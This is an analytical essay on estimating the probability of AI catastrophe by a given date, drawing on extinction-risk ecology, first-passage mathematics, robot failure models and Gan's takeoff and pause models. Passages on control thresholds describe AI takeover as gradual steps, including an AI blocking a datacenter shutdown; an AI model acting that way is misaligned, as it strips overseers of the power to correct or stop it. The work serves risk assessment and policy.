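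Criterion E is one of five criteria, and a species needs to meet only one to be classified as threatened. *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Red List covered 172,620 species by 2025 and that assessors most often rely on criterion B, which concerns the size of a species' range and needs no estimate of extinction probability. So even in the field that invented quasi-extinction, most assessors rely on signs of risk such as a small range or falling numbers.

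Criterion E is about extinction in the wild, so a species that survives only in zoos already counts as extinct under this criterion. Semmens and colleagues replaced extinction in the wild with quasi-extinction and found that monarchs would be Endangered at every threshold they tried except the lowest. This substitution makes the rule stricter, because a population can fall below a quasi-extinction threshold and still survive. It is a fair reading of the rule only if populations that fall below the threshold almost always go extinct.

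### Early and late thresholds for losing control

*How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends that the US government cap the existential risk that AI companies run, for example at 1% a month. Such a cap needs a definition of irreversible AI takeover. The group points out that a takeover would probably have many steps, each giving the AI a little more power. An early threshold would be when a chief executive can no longer turn off their company's datacenter, or when the US government can no longer shut down the leading AI companies. A late threshold would be the death of more than a billion people.

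Governments may lose the power to intervene long before the world crosses a late threshold. Suppose humans lose control of AI at a constant hazard rate of 2% a year, and a billion deaths always follow four years later.

| Horizon | Control lost by then | A billion dead by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.0% | 0% |
| 4 years | 7.7% | 0% |
| 5 years | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 10 years | 18.1% | 11.3% |
| 50 years | 63.2% | 60.1% |

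Over five years, the risk would be 2% if we count deaths and 9.5% if we count the loss of control. The difference comes from futures in which control is lost within the five years but the deaths come later. As with the monarchs, the choice of threshold matters less over a long horizon.

The choice of threshold matters most under a monthly cap. Suppose a regulator checks at the start of each month that humans are still in control, then asks for the chance of a billion deaths within that month. The answer would be zero every time until humans had lost control, and by then the regulator could no longer do anything about it.

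AI Futures Project prefers early thresholds but admits that people may find them harder to agree on and that they are still somewhat vague. For example, a chief executive who cannot turn off a datacenter because of a faulty switch has not lost control of it to an AI. Even if an AI did block the shutdown, the local utility might still be able to cut the power. The ability to shut something down is also hard to verify without trying, so the world could cross an early threshold without anyone noticing.

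An early threshold also does not cover every route to the late one. A person might use an obedient AI system to help kill a billion people while its developer could still turn it off at any time. A risk estimate that counts only the loss of control would leave this out. An assessor who cares about both events needs a probability for each and the chance that one leads to the other.

### Gradual and permanent losses

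Some catastrophes may cross the threshold at no obvious moment. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. In a decisive catastrophe, an overt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system destroys civilization or cripples it beyond recovery. In an accumulative one, smaller harms from AI gradually weaken political and economic institutions until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

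Suppose institutions become too weak in 2035 to survive a severe shock, and the shock arrives in 2045. An estimate for 2040 that counts only the collapse will leave this case out. But dating the catastrophe to 2035 would be premature if people could still have rebuilt the institutions before the shock. Ecologists would look for the point at which rebuilding becomes very unlikely. Monarch butterflies face a similar danger. As a colony shrinks, each butterfly has less protection from the cold, so a winter storm may kill a colony that would have survived it at full size.

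*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates a civilization-scale catastrophe from three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse, and permanent loss of human influence over the future. Write C for the catastrophe, E for any of the permanent outcomes, and Q for the chance of avoiding all of them if the catastrophe happens. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

If the catastrophe has a 10% chance by some date and Q, the chance that humanity recovers from it, is 80%, this route contributes 2%. The other term covers cases such as people slowly and peacefully handing decisions to machines and never being able to take them back. If those cases have a 3% chance, the total is 5%. An estimate of the catastrophe alone would be 10%, but most of that would come from disasters that humanity recovers from, and it would leave out the peaceful route.

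An estimate with a date is hard to check if the catastrophe has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. In the claim "humans permanently lose control by 2036", the date limits when the loss begins, but the loss must also last through every later year, so nobody could confirm the claim by examining the world in 2036. It is more practical to forecast a loss that people could observe by the date and to estimate the chance of recovery separately.

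### Where the comparison with ecology fails

There is no agreed way to measure human control, unlike fish populations, which ecologists can count. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human agency as a number from 0 to 1, but the scale is uncalibrated and has no threshold. It also leaves open how to treat a world in which a few people keep a great deal of influence and everyone else has none. The AI Futures Project's examples don't need a scale because they use tests of whether a particular person or institution can still shut something down. But different tests can give different results on the same day, and there is no measure of total control to decide between them.

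Even with population counts, the 95% confidence interval for an extinction probability often runs from 0 to 1 when the data are sparse or noisy, according to Snover and Heppell in *Application of diffusion approximation for risk assessments of sea turtle populations*. Still, ecologists can test their rules on species that have already died out. Akçakaya and colleagues describe an exercise in which assessors applied the Red List criteria to pairs of related species, one extinct and one surviving, using only data from before the extinction. The assessors generally put the extinct species in the high-threat categories and the survivors in the low ones, though they often interpreted the same evidence differently. There is no comparable set of civilizations that lost control of AI, so nobody can use this method to check whether a proposed threshold is a point of no return.

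Some threshold crossings are also reversible. Trouillier and colleagues distinguish the chance that a population ever falls below a threshold within a period from the chance that it is below the threshold at the end. The two are the same for extinction. But if a company loses control of a datacenter for two days in 2030 and then recovers it, the event counts toward "control lost at some point by 2036" but not toward "control absent at the end of 2036". The formula 1 − e^(−H) gives the first probability, which can only rise as the horizon lengthens, while the second can also fall.

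A definition could exclude brief lapses by requiring the loss to last, say, thirty days. But each added day delays the point at which the loss counts as a catastrophe, and thirty days might be too long to wait with a fast-moving AI system.

### Perrier's threshold model

A threshold would be especially useful if the chance of crossing it were also the chance of enormous harm. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, looks for conditions under which the two are nearly equal. The model has a random quantity α and a critical threshold α_c. Below the threshold, the AI system stays in a safe state and the loss, Y, is zero. Above it, the system jumps to a new state, and a bigger jump causes a bigger loss. Perrier's theorem says that for large values of y,

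Pr(Y > y) = Pr(α ≥ α_c + η(y)),

where the offset η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows. If this is right, the chance of an extreme loss is almost the same as the chance of crossing the threshold.

Part of the result assumes only that no loss occurs below the threshold. Every loss then requires a crossing, so if the chance of crossing is 1%, the chance of any loss, however large, is at most 1%. This limit would be valuable to a regulator, but it doesn't hold if serious harm can happen below the threshold, as when someone misuses a system that is fully under control.

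The claim that crossings and extreme losses are almost equally likely depends on the shrinking offset. If losses are always finite, the chance of a loss above y must fall to zero as y increases, while the chance of crossing stays the same. The two can stay close as y grows only if almost every crossing causes an infinite loss. Perrier assumes instead that the new state becomes infinitely large as α approaches the threshold from above, which makes the narrowest crossings the most harmful. Near the threshold, losses above y would then come from values of α less than η(y) above it, whereas in the theorem they come from values further above it.

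Perrier's main example, the fold, has the opposite problem. The fold is a standard form in catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden jumps between stable states. The new state grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold, so a slight crossing causes only a slight loss. If the loss is the square of the state, α must go a hundred times as far past the threshold to make the loss a hundred times as large, and the offset grows instead of shrinking. The formula for the fold, V = x³ − αx, also has no stable state when α is below zero, so the system has no safe state to jump from.

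According to the theorem, the losses also follow a Pareto-like distribution, in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. With the square-root rule and either loss function Perrier suggests, |x| or x², they do so only if α already has such a distribution, so the extreme values come from α.

A weaker version of the result holds. If there is no loss below the threshold and every crossing causes a loss greater than some amount L, then the chance of a loss greater than L equals the chance of crossing. This requires the threshold to be a real point of no return, and evidence for that has to come from studying AI systems and the institutions around them.

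Perrier does not specify what α measures but suggests computing resources, "agenticness" or the strength of attacks on a system's safeguards. The model has no time variable, so its crossing probability has no time horizon. The probability of crossing by a given date would depend on how α changes from month to month, which Perrier leaves to future work.

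## Calculating the chance of crossing a threshold by a given date

To estimate when a measured quantity will cross its critical threshold, an assessor needs a model of how the quantity changes over time, which Perrier leaves out. The simplest model has three parameters: the quantity's starting distance below the threshold (a), its average change per year, or drift (μ), and the size of the random variation around that drift (σ). The drift is positive if the quantity is heading toward the threshold and negative if it is heading away. Mathematicians call this process Brownian motion with drift, and they call the time at which the quantity first reaches the threshold the first-passage time.

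The standard deviation of the total change grows with the square root of time, because random rises and falls partly cancel. If σ is 0.2 per square-root year, the standard deviation is 0.2 after one year and 0.4 after four.

### Counting the paths that cross

Suppose the threshold is 1 unit above the starting value, σ is 0.2 and there is no drift. After five years the standard deviation is 0.2 × √5, or 0.447, so the threshold is 2.24 standard deviations from the start. The chance that the quantity is above the threshold at the end of the five years is 1.27%. But some paths cross the threshold and fall back below it before then. A path that has just reached the threshold is equally likely to finish above or below it, so the chance of crossing at some point in the five years is twice 1.27%, or 2.5%.

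If there is drift, the mirror images are no longer equally likely, and the formula needs a factor to correct for this:

P(crossing by T) = Φ((μT − a)/(σ√T)) + e^(2μa/σ²) × Φ((−μT − a)/(σ√T))

Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. *First-passage time distribution of a Brownian motion* (Mazzolo, 2023) traces the distribution of crossing times to Erwin Schrödinger in 1915.

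The first term is the chance of finishing above the threshold, and the second is the chance of crossing it and finishing below. With a drift of 0.1, they are 13.2% and 5.9% after five years. Someone who checked only at the end of the fifth year would miss nearly a third of the crossings.

As T grows, the total goes to one if μ is zero or positive. If μ is negative, it goes to e^(−2|μ|a/σ²), which is less than one, because the quantity may move so far from the threshold that it never returns. These are the results for three drifts, with a = 1 and σ = 0.2:

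| Horizon | Drift −0.02 a year | No drift | Drift 0.1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 5 years | 1.5% | 2.5% | 19.1% |
| 20 years | 15.1% | 26.4% | 92.7% |
| 100 years | 32.1% | 61.7% | over 99.9% |
| No end date | 36.8% | 100% | 100% |

Crossing is certain eventually with either no drift or a drift of 0.1, but crossing within five years is about seven and a half times as likely with the drift of 0.1. The five-year figures can also mislead, because they are fairly close for no drift and a drift of −0.02, even though the negative drift leaves a 63% chance of never crossing.

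The drift and the variation are constant in this model, but the hazard rate changes over time. It starts near zero because the quantity needs time to reach the threshold. With no drift, multiplying the first year's risk by five would underestimate the five-year risk by a factor of thousands. With a drift of 0.1, the hazard rate eventually settles at about 12.5% a year. With no drift, it rises and then declines, reaching about 0.5% a year after a century, but the decline is too slow for the cumulative hazard to level off. The cumulative hazard does level off with the negative drift, because the rate falls faster.

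Errors in the inputs matter more over short horizons. With a drift of −0.02, doubling σ raises the eventual probability from 37% to 78% and the five-year probability from 1.5% to 23%. Doubling the distance to the threshold instead cuts the eventual probability to 14% and the five-year probability to about three in a million.

Insurance mathematicians have a version of the formula for definitions that ignore brief crossings, such as the thirty-day rule for a loss of control. *Ruin probability with Parisian delay for a spectrally negative Lévy risk process* (2010) treats an insurer as ruined only if its reserves stay below zero for longer than a set period. With a drift of −0.02, the chance of ever crossing the threshold is 37%. It falls to 34% if the crossing must last thirty days and to 29% if it must last a year.

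### An infinite average wait

Without drift, the quantity is certain to cross the threshold, but the average time it takes is infinite. The thesis *Extreme value statistics and optimization problems in stochastic processes* (2023) calls this an apparent paradox and explains that the chance of very long waits declines too slowly for the average to be finite. In the example, half of all paths cross within 55 years, but 38% have still not crossed after a century and 4% have not crossed after ten thousand years. Each time the horizon quadruples, the share that has not crossed only halves.

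An average waiting time is therefore a poor measure of safety. The thesis notes that returning the quantity to its starting point from time to time makes the average finite instead of infinite. If somebody resets the quantity every year, its chance of crossing the threshold is about one in 1.7 million per year, so half of all paths survive for at least 1.2 million years, compared with 55 years without resets. Resetting makes the average finite because it stops the quantity from wandering far from the threshold, but it also prevents nearly all the early crossings.

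### From animal counts to extinction risk

Ecologists apply the same formula to the logarithm of a population's size, because good and bad years change a population by a percentage rather than by a fixed number of animals. In *Extinction dynamics of age-structured populations in a fluctuating environment*, Lande and Orzack (1988) derive the probability of extinction before a given time for populations with several age groups, whose birth and death rates vary from year to year. In *Estimation of growth and extinction parameters for endangered species*, Dennis, Munholland and Scott (1991) describe how to estimate the growth rate and extinction risk of real populations. They point out that a species with a negative average growth rate may prosper for a while, and that one with a positive rate may become endangered.

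The simplest version of the method needs only a series of yearly counts. An ecologist takes the logarithm of each count and subtracts the previous year's logarithm. The mean of these differences is the growth rate, and their variance is σ². The distance a is the logarithm of the ratio of the latest count to the quasi-extinction threshold. The drift μ is the growth rate with its sign reversed, because a growing population moves away from the threshold.

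Suppose a population has 100 animals, the threshold is 20, the logarithm of the population rises by 0.02 a year on average, and σ is 0.2. The distance is ln 5, or about 1.61. The population has exactly a 20% chance of ever falling to 20 and about a 10% chance of doing so within fifty years, even though it grows on average.

The method now takes a few lines of code. An example for Kendall's *pinvGauss*, a function for the statistical language R, uses 39 counts of grizzly bears to calculate the risk of falling to 20 bears for every horizon from one to a hundred years. Standard functions for this distribution assume that crossing is certain, but Kendall's also covers growing populations, which may never cross.

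Counts can fluctuate more than the population does. Holmes and colleagues separate variation that carries forward, such as a bad breeding year that leaves fewer animals to breed the next year, from counting errors, which don't affect later counts. Some natural cycles also behave like counting errors, such as those in the number of chinook salmon that return to spawn each year.

Including counting error in σ exaggerates the risk. Suppose that each count of the hundred animals also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale. Each yearly difference includes two of these errors, so its variance is 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.12, three times the true σ². With this value, the formula gives a 58% chance of ever falling to 20 animals, instead of 20%.

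Holmes and colleagues avoid this by comparing counts over different intervals. Over ten years the variance is 10 × 0.04 + 0.08, or 0.48. Each extra year adds 0.04, which is the true σ², while the 0.08 from counting errors stays the same. So with enough years of data, ecologists can separate the two kinds of variation without knowing the size of the counting errors in advance.

### Populations that hover around a level

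The basic formula lets a growing population grow forever. In reality, food and space run out, and crowding pushes a large population back down. Holmes and colleagues compare this to a random walk in a bowl, where the population moves around near the bottom and cannot escape over the sides.

A population may fluctuate around a stable size for centuries before it dies out. During that time, the probabilities of its possible sizes, given that it has not yet gone extinct, settle into a stable pattern called a quasi-stationary distribution. *Population dynamics*, a set of notes from the University of Helsinki, shows that a population starting from this distribution has a constant hazard rate. Animals in that model die one at a time, so only a population of one can go extinct at the next death. The hazard rate is therefore the chance that a surviving population has only one animal, multiplied by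 the death rate of a lone animal. If that chance is one in a thousand and the death rate is 0.5 a year, the hazard rate is 0.0005 a year and the average wait for extinction is 2,000 years.

This is a reason to use the constant hazard assumed in the simplest risk calculations. A constant hazard is a good approximation if the population settles into its quasi-stationary distribution long before it is likely to die out, and if the bowl keeps its shape. A population that has just lost most of its habitat, for example, meets neither condition.

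A pull back toward the starting level can greatly reduce near-term risk and still leave an eventual crossing certain. Suppose the quantity has no drift, the threshold is 1 away, σ = 0.2, and the pull has a strength of 0.5 a year for each unit of distance. The average wait for a crossing is then about 280,000 years, and the chance over the first five years is under 0.002%. If a steady drift of −0.02 a year replaces the pull, the five-year chance is 1.5%, hundreds of times higher. But the chance of ever crossing is only 37%, because nothing stops the quantity from moving away forever.

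### Robots that are certain to fall

Byl and Tedrake (2009), in *Metastable Walking Machines*, studied simple models of robots walking on uneven ground. If the sizes of the bumps follow a bell curve, the robot will eventually meet one large enough to make it fall. They therefore reject the label "stable" for such robots. But they also consider "unstable" misleading for a machine that may walk for a very long time, so they borrow the word "metastable" from physics. Diamonds are metastable, and so are recordings on magnetic tape, which fade slowly in storage.

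Their simplest model is a rimless wheel, which has eight spokes around a central weight and rolls downhill from spoke to spoke. On a steady slope of eight degrees, it rolls forever. When the slope varied randomly at each step, with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, the wheel took an average of 643,600 steps to stop. Its starting speed made almost no difference after a few steps, because the wheel quickly reached its quasi-stationary distribution. From then on, the chance of failure was about 1.6 in a million per step, or 0.16% over a thousand steps and 1.5% over ten thousand.

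Byl and Tedrake also modeled a pair of two-legged walkers that differed only in how their weight was distributed. On the same gently uneven ground, one averaged 180,000 steps before falling and the other about 20, though both were certain to fall eventually.

Byl and Tedrake compared designs by their average time to failure and built controllers to lengthen it. But an engineer can't tell from an average how likely a robot is to complete an hour's work. Steinhardt and Tedrake, in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, set out to guarantee an upper limit on the chance of failure within a fixed time. Traditional methods prove that a system survives the worst possible disturbance. They can't do this if disturbances have no maximum size, because some disturbance would always be large enough to cause failure.

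Their method assigns every state of the machine a danger score that is never negative. The score must be at least some large number B outside the safe region, and its average must not rise by more than a small amount c per step inside it. If the score starts at s, its average after N steps is at most s + cN. Since each failure adds at least B to the score at that point, the chance of failure within N steps can be no more than (s + cN)/B. (For this calculation, the machine stops as soon as it leaves the safe region.)

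For example, suppose the score starts at zero, rises by at most 0.001 per step on average, and is at least 100 outside the safe region. The chance of failure within 1,000 steps is then at most 1%. After 100,000 steps the limit reaches 100% and is no longer useful. An older form of the method required that the score never rise on average, which would give a guarantee with no end date. But Steinhardt and Tedrake note that no such score exists if disturbances continue even when the machine is perfectly balanced. Allowing a small rise makes a guarantee possible, but only for a limited time. The mathematician Harold Kushner had worked out limits of this kind on the chance of failure in the 1960s, and Steinhardt and Tedrake added an efficient way for a computer to find good scores.

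The guarantees can be very cautious. Steinhardt and Tedrake proved that a pendulum balanced upright by a controller had less than a one in a thousand chance of tipping more than 30 degrees within an hour. Their estimate for a simplified version of the pendulum was about one in ten billion. For the rimless wheel, they could prove only that the chance of stopping stays below 50% for the first 12,647 steps. If the wheel takes an average of 643,600 steps before stopping and the hazard is constant, the chance would actually reach 50% after about 446,000 steps. Even that proof used a simplified version of the random slopes, and a more accurate version reduced the guarantee to 50 steps. Steinhardt and Tedrake reply that engineers mostly need to know the conditions in which a robot has, say, a 99% chance of success. For the pendulum, the method found nearly all of those conditions.

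More recently, Ghanbarpour, Berger and Sankaranarayanan (2025), in *Controlled Supermartingale Functions for Stochastic Differential Equations*, gave a method for designing the controller and the guarantee together. The engineer specifies the starting states, the unsafe states, a time horizon and a maximum probability. A computer then searches for a way of steering the system that keeps the chance of reaching an unsafe state within the horizon below that maximum, though it may not find one. The method also requires a score whose average never rises, so when disturbances persist around the point of balance, it has the same problem that Steinhardt and Tedrake described.

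All these guarantees depend on equations for how the machine moves and how large its disturbances are. Engineers have such equations for a pendulum, but nobody has them for a society's loss of control over AI. For now, the method can be used to state a safety claim about AI, by specifying the states, the time horizon and the maximum probability, but not to prove one.

### What breaks the formula for AI

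The first-passage formula assumes that the quantity moves smoothly, passing through every level on the way to the threshold. AI capabilities may instead jump when a company trains a stronger model, and Gan points out that nobody yet knows the properties of such a model.

Jumps can greatly change the near-term risk even if the average and the variance stay the same. Suppose that a quantity moves away from its threshold by a steady 0.02 a year, but has a 1% chance each year of jumping 2 toward it. The average yearly change is zero and the variance is 0.04, exactly as in the example with no drift and σ = 0.2. If the threshold is 1 away, any jump in the first fifty years crosses it. The risk in the first year is 1%, whereas the formula gives less than one in a million. Over five years the risk is 4.9%, and the formula gives 2.5%. There is also no warning, because the quantity moves steadily away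 from the threshold until it jumps. Byl and Tedrake's wheel behaved somewhat like this. Most of its failures came suddenly from ordinary speeds, and few came after it had slowed almost to a stop.

Jumps can also reduce risk. *First-passage properties of the jump process with a drift* (2025) analyzes a quantity that moves steadily toward a boundary while random jumps carry it away. Suppose AI progress erodes a safety margin by 0.1 a year and occasional safety discoveries restore 0.5 on average. The margin will certainly run out eventually if discoveries come less than once every five years on average, but there is some chance it never will if they come more often.

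The formula also leaves out feedback, because it keeps μ and σ fixed however close the threshold is. In the example of a many-step AI takeover, each step makes the next easier for the AI, so the drift would speed up as control weakened. A near miss could have the opposite effect if it frightened governments into acting. Even a simple pull toward a fixed level makes the mathematics much harder. Mazzolo notes that mathematicians have an exact formula for its crossing times only when the threshold is at that level. Computer simulation can replace a formula, but only if somebody knows how strong the feedback is. Ginzburg and colleagues warn that extinction probabilities are sensitive to how crowding affects growth, so the quality of an ecologist's estimate depends on the evidence about that effect. An estimate for AI would need similar evidence about how developers, governments and AI systems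 respond as control weakens.

The most serious difficulty is that human control over AI has no agreed measure, so nobody can observe the distance to the threshold, the drift or the variation.

Uncertainty about the distance to the threshold can by itself dominate a near-term estimate. In the example with no drift, the five-year risk is 2.5% when the threshold is 1 away. If the threshold is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 away, the average distance is still 1, but the risk is 26.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 1.5, which averages to about 13%. The eventual probability is 100% at either distance. An estimate with a date is therefore more useful for a decision, but it also depends more on the distance, which nobody can measure.

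Different processes can give the same crossing probability for every date, so knowing those probabilities exactly would not reveal the process behind them. Mazzolo constructed processes whose drift changes with time and position, but whose crossing times have exactly the same distribution as those of a quantity with a steady negative drift. In one of them, a quantity that has gone long enough without crossing the threshold can no longer reach it, whereas a quantity with a steady negative drift is at risk of crossing whenever it comes close. Two assessors could therefore agree on the chance of catastrophe by every date and still disagree about whether a close call in 2060 would be dangerous.

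## Hazard rates that change as AI capabilities and safety knowledge grow

The hazard rate for AI catastrophe is non-stationary, meaning that it changes over time. Companies release stronger models every few months, and more people use them for more kinds of work, which tends to raise the rate. Researchers also learn how to make the models safer, which lowers it. A constant hazard rate suits more stable conditions, such as those of an animal population that has settled into an unchanging habitat.

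An estimate of the risk can go out of date as soon as a new model appears. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that new models had completed one of its hacking tests in every run that reached the end, although the previous model had never succeeded. A forecast based on the older model's record would have been badly wrong about the new models, no matter how many failures it included. The result doesn't measure the hazard rate for catastrophe, but it is a reason to doubt that the rate stays the same from one model to the next.

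### State hazard and step hazard

Gan divides the danger from AI into two kinds, using a distinction from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in the world. It builds up for as long as the system operates, because there are more chances for people to misuse it or for it to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. It builds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes.

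Suppose a lab wants to reach a certain level of capability. The state hazard is 0.01 a month along the way, and the advance itself carries a step hazard of 0.12, however long it takes. If the lab takes twelve months, the cumulative hazard is 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24, which gives a 21% probability of catastrophe. If it takes twenty-four months, the accumulated state hazard doubles but the step hazard doesn't change, so the cumulative hazard is 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.36 and the probability is 30%.

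The general formula adds up the hazard by capability instead of by month. Let F be the level of capability, h(F) the state hazard per month at that level, and k(F) the step hazard per unit of capability gained. A lab that advances at speed dF/dt spends 1/(dF/dt) months on each unit of capability, so

H = ∫ h(F)/(dF/dt) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

The speed appears only in the first integral. Halving the speed doubles the accumulated state hazard, and a complete pause stops the step hazard from accumulating while the state hazard continues to accumulate.

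If nothing else changed, slowing down could only make it more dangerous to reach a given level of AI capability. A lab could avoid the risk of later steps by never taking them, but taking them slowly would not reduce that risk. The case for going slowly therefore depends on what people learn in the extra time.

### Gan's model of a takeoff

Gan adds this learning to a model of what the AI Futures Project calls the takeoff period. The period starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering, where F = 0, and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, where F = 1.

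The first equation describes progress in capability:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is the lab's total computing power, or compute, and x is the share that goes to capability research. Compute doubles every six months. Gan sets ε to one half, so a lab needs four times as much research compute to go twice as fast. φ(F) reflects how much the AI helps with the research, and it grows tenfold over the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts eighteen months, compute grows eightfold, which by itself makes research about 2.8 times as fast. With the tenfold gain from better AI, research ends up about 28 times as fast as it began.

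The second equation describes the growth of safety knowledge, S:

dS/dt = σ × y(s)

Here σ is the amount a lab learns per month when it spends the usual 5% of its compute on safety. The multiplier y(s) is 1 when the safety share s is 5%, and it rises with s. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because a lab learns something by studying the models it has deployed. The other half grows with the square root of s. Moving all compute into safety research multiplies safety compute by 20 but makes learning only about 2.7 times as fast.

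The third equation gives the hazard rate:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The brackets contain the state hazard and the step hazard per month. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same factor. For example, adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

The equation has no separate term for wider use. One policy Gan studies is a pause in which the lab gives all its compute to customers, up from 45%. This would more than double customers' computing power without raising the state hazard. If more use means more chances for something to go wrong, the model makes such a pause look safer than it is.

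The main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. In the group's worked example, a full-speed takeoff lasts eighteen months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.386. The group puts the probability at about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assumed other inputs, such as an even split between state and step hazard. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a companion paper that uses the same takeoff model, includes a table showing which numbers come from the AI Futures Project, which Gan assumed and which Gan fitted to the others.

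The least certain input is the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured in units of hazard. Gan infers it from the 40% figure, treating the government's policy as a twelve-month pause at the start of the takeoff. A 40% probability is a cumulative hazard of 0.511. The pause itself adds 0.018, because even the first AI model carries some danger, so the year of research has to cut the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. To do this, each month of research must reduce all later hazard by 8.3%. Because this rate is derived from the 40% figure, citing Gan's model as evidence that a year's pause cuts the risk from 75% to 40% would be circular. The model can only be used to work out what else would follow if that judgment were right.

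Some of the results depend less on the 75% full-speed risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, tests a policy that moves compute from customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff. The policy lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the full-speed risk is 25%. The cumulative hazard falls by nearly half in both cases, as the third equation suggests, because safety knowledge removes a percentage of the hazard, whatever its original size.

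### A short window before a steep rise

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), another companion paper, describes a scenario in which the hazard rate at full speed rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month, about 250 times as high. A rate of 1.20 that lasted a whole month would mean a 70% chance of catastrophe in that month. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three of the scenario's eighteen months.

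The first fifteen months therefore account for a quarter of 1.386, or about 0.35, which gives a 29% chance of catastrophe. If no catastrophe happens in those months, the remaining 1.04 gives a 65% chance of one in the next three. The chance of surviving both periods is 0.71 × 0.35, or 25%, which matches the original 75% chance of catastrophe.

Gan's formulas also show how far off a forecast would be if it assumed that the average rate so far would continue:

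| Months since the start | Probability of catastrophe so far | Forecast for all 18 months from the average rate so far | Probability over the remaining months, for those who get that far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4% | 12% | 74% |
| 12 | 15% | 21% | 71% |
| 15 | 29% | 33% | 65% |

An assessor who knew the exact risk of the first six months and assumed a constant hazard rate would forecast a 12% risk for the whole takeoff, but the scenario's figure is 75%. Using the exact risk of the first fifteen months would raise the forecast only to 33%. Both forecasts start from correct estimates but are too low because the average hazard rate over the last three months is about fifteen times the average over the first fifteen.

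A long window can mislead in the opposite direction. Spreading the 75% evenly over eighteen months gives a hazard rate of 0.077 a month, about sixteen times the true rate at the start. Someone who applied that average to the first model would estimate a 7% chance of it causing a catastrophe in its first month, instead of about 0.5%.

Gan assumed the three-quarters figure, so the takeoff scenario is not evidence that real danger would be concentrated at the end. But accelerating progress alone would produce some concentration. In the scenario, AI gains as much capability in the last three months as in the previous fifteen, so even if every unit of capability carried the same hazard, the last three months would contain about half the total.

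### When a pause reduces the risk

Gan derives a simple test for whether to pause. Let m be the safety knowledge that a month of pausing produces, A the cumulative hazard that still lies ahead, and w the current hazard rate while development stands still. If the lab resumes the same path afterward, a short pause lowers the cumulative hazard by

m × A − w

for each month it lasts. The first term is the later hazard that the new knowledge removes, and the second is the danger of waiting.

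At the start of the takeoff, with the usual 5% of compute going to safety, a month's pause saves 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The saving shrinks as the takeoff continues, and from month 15.9 a pause does more harm than good, because the existing model is by then dangerous to keep running and there is less hazard ahead for new knowledge to remove. If the lab moves its capability research compute into safety during the pause, pausing is worthwhile until month 16.7. If it gives all its compute to customers instead, it learns at half the usual speed, and pausing is worthwhile only until month 14.8.

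In this scenario, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15% if the lab stops capability research for the first twelve months, moves that compute into safety, and then follows its original path a year late. Starting the pause later is no better unless early safety knowledge becomes less useful as AI advances. If half of that knowledge is lost over the takeoff, and stronger models also make safety research three times as productive by the end, the best time to start is month 9.2. The risk is then 27%, only slightly lower than the 30% from pausing immediately.

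Gan also examines a more extreme plan, in which the lab spends all its compute on safety for a year before it advances at all. Because compute quadruples during that year, the lab can then follow its original path with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50% and use the rest for safety research. This lowers the probability of catastrophe to 2%. But customers receive nothing for thirty months, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of the services they would have had.

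These benefits depend on the productivity of safety research. With a twelve-month pause that moves research compute into safety and starts at the best time, the probability of catastrophe falls by about 55 percentage points in the main scenario. It falls by 35 points if safety research is half as productive and by 21 if it is a quarter as productive. (Gan adjusts the hazards in each case so that the full-speed risk stays at 75%.)

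Slowing AI development can raise the probability of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing. Gan considers a rule that requires labs to reserve most of their compute for customers and safety, which leaves 7.7% for capability research and lengthens the takeoff from eighteen months to thirty. When safety research is useless, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer at every capability level and learns nothing from the delay.

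A twelve-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything during it. The lab waits while its AI is relatively harmless, and its compute keeps growing, so when it resumes it passes through the dangerous later levels faster than it otherwise would have. It finishes only about five months late. This result assumes that a given step is no more dangerous when a lab takes it quickly. If rapid catching up makes each step riskier, the pause could raise the total risk.

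Competition makes the extra time hard to use. In Gan's paper on racing labs, three competing labs finish the takeoff in eighteen months with a 75% risk. A common rule that serves their joint interests would stretch the takeoff to sixty-nine months and lower the risk to 4.1%. Gan chose the strength of the competition to produce the eighteen-month figure, so only the effect of the common rule is a finding of the model. That effect reflects a plausible problem, in which a lab gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed creates.

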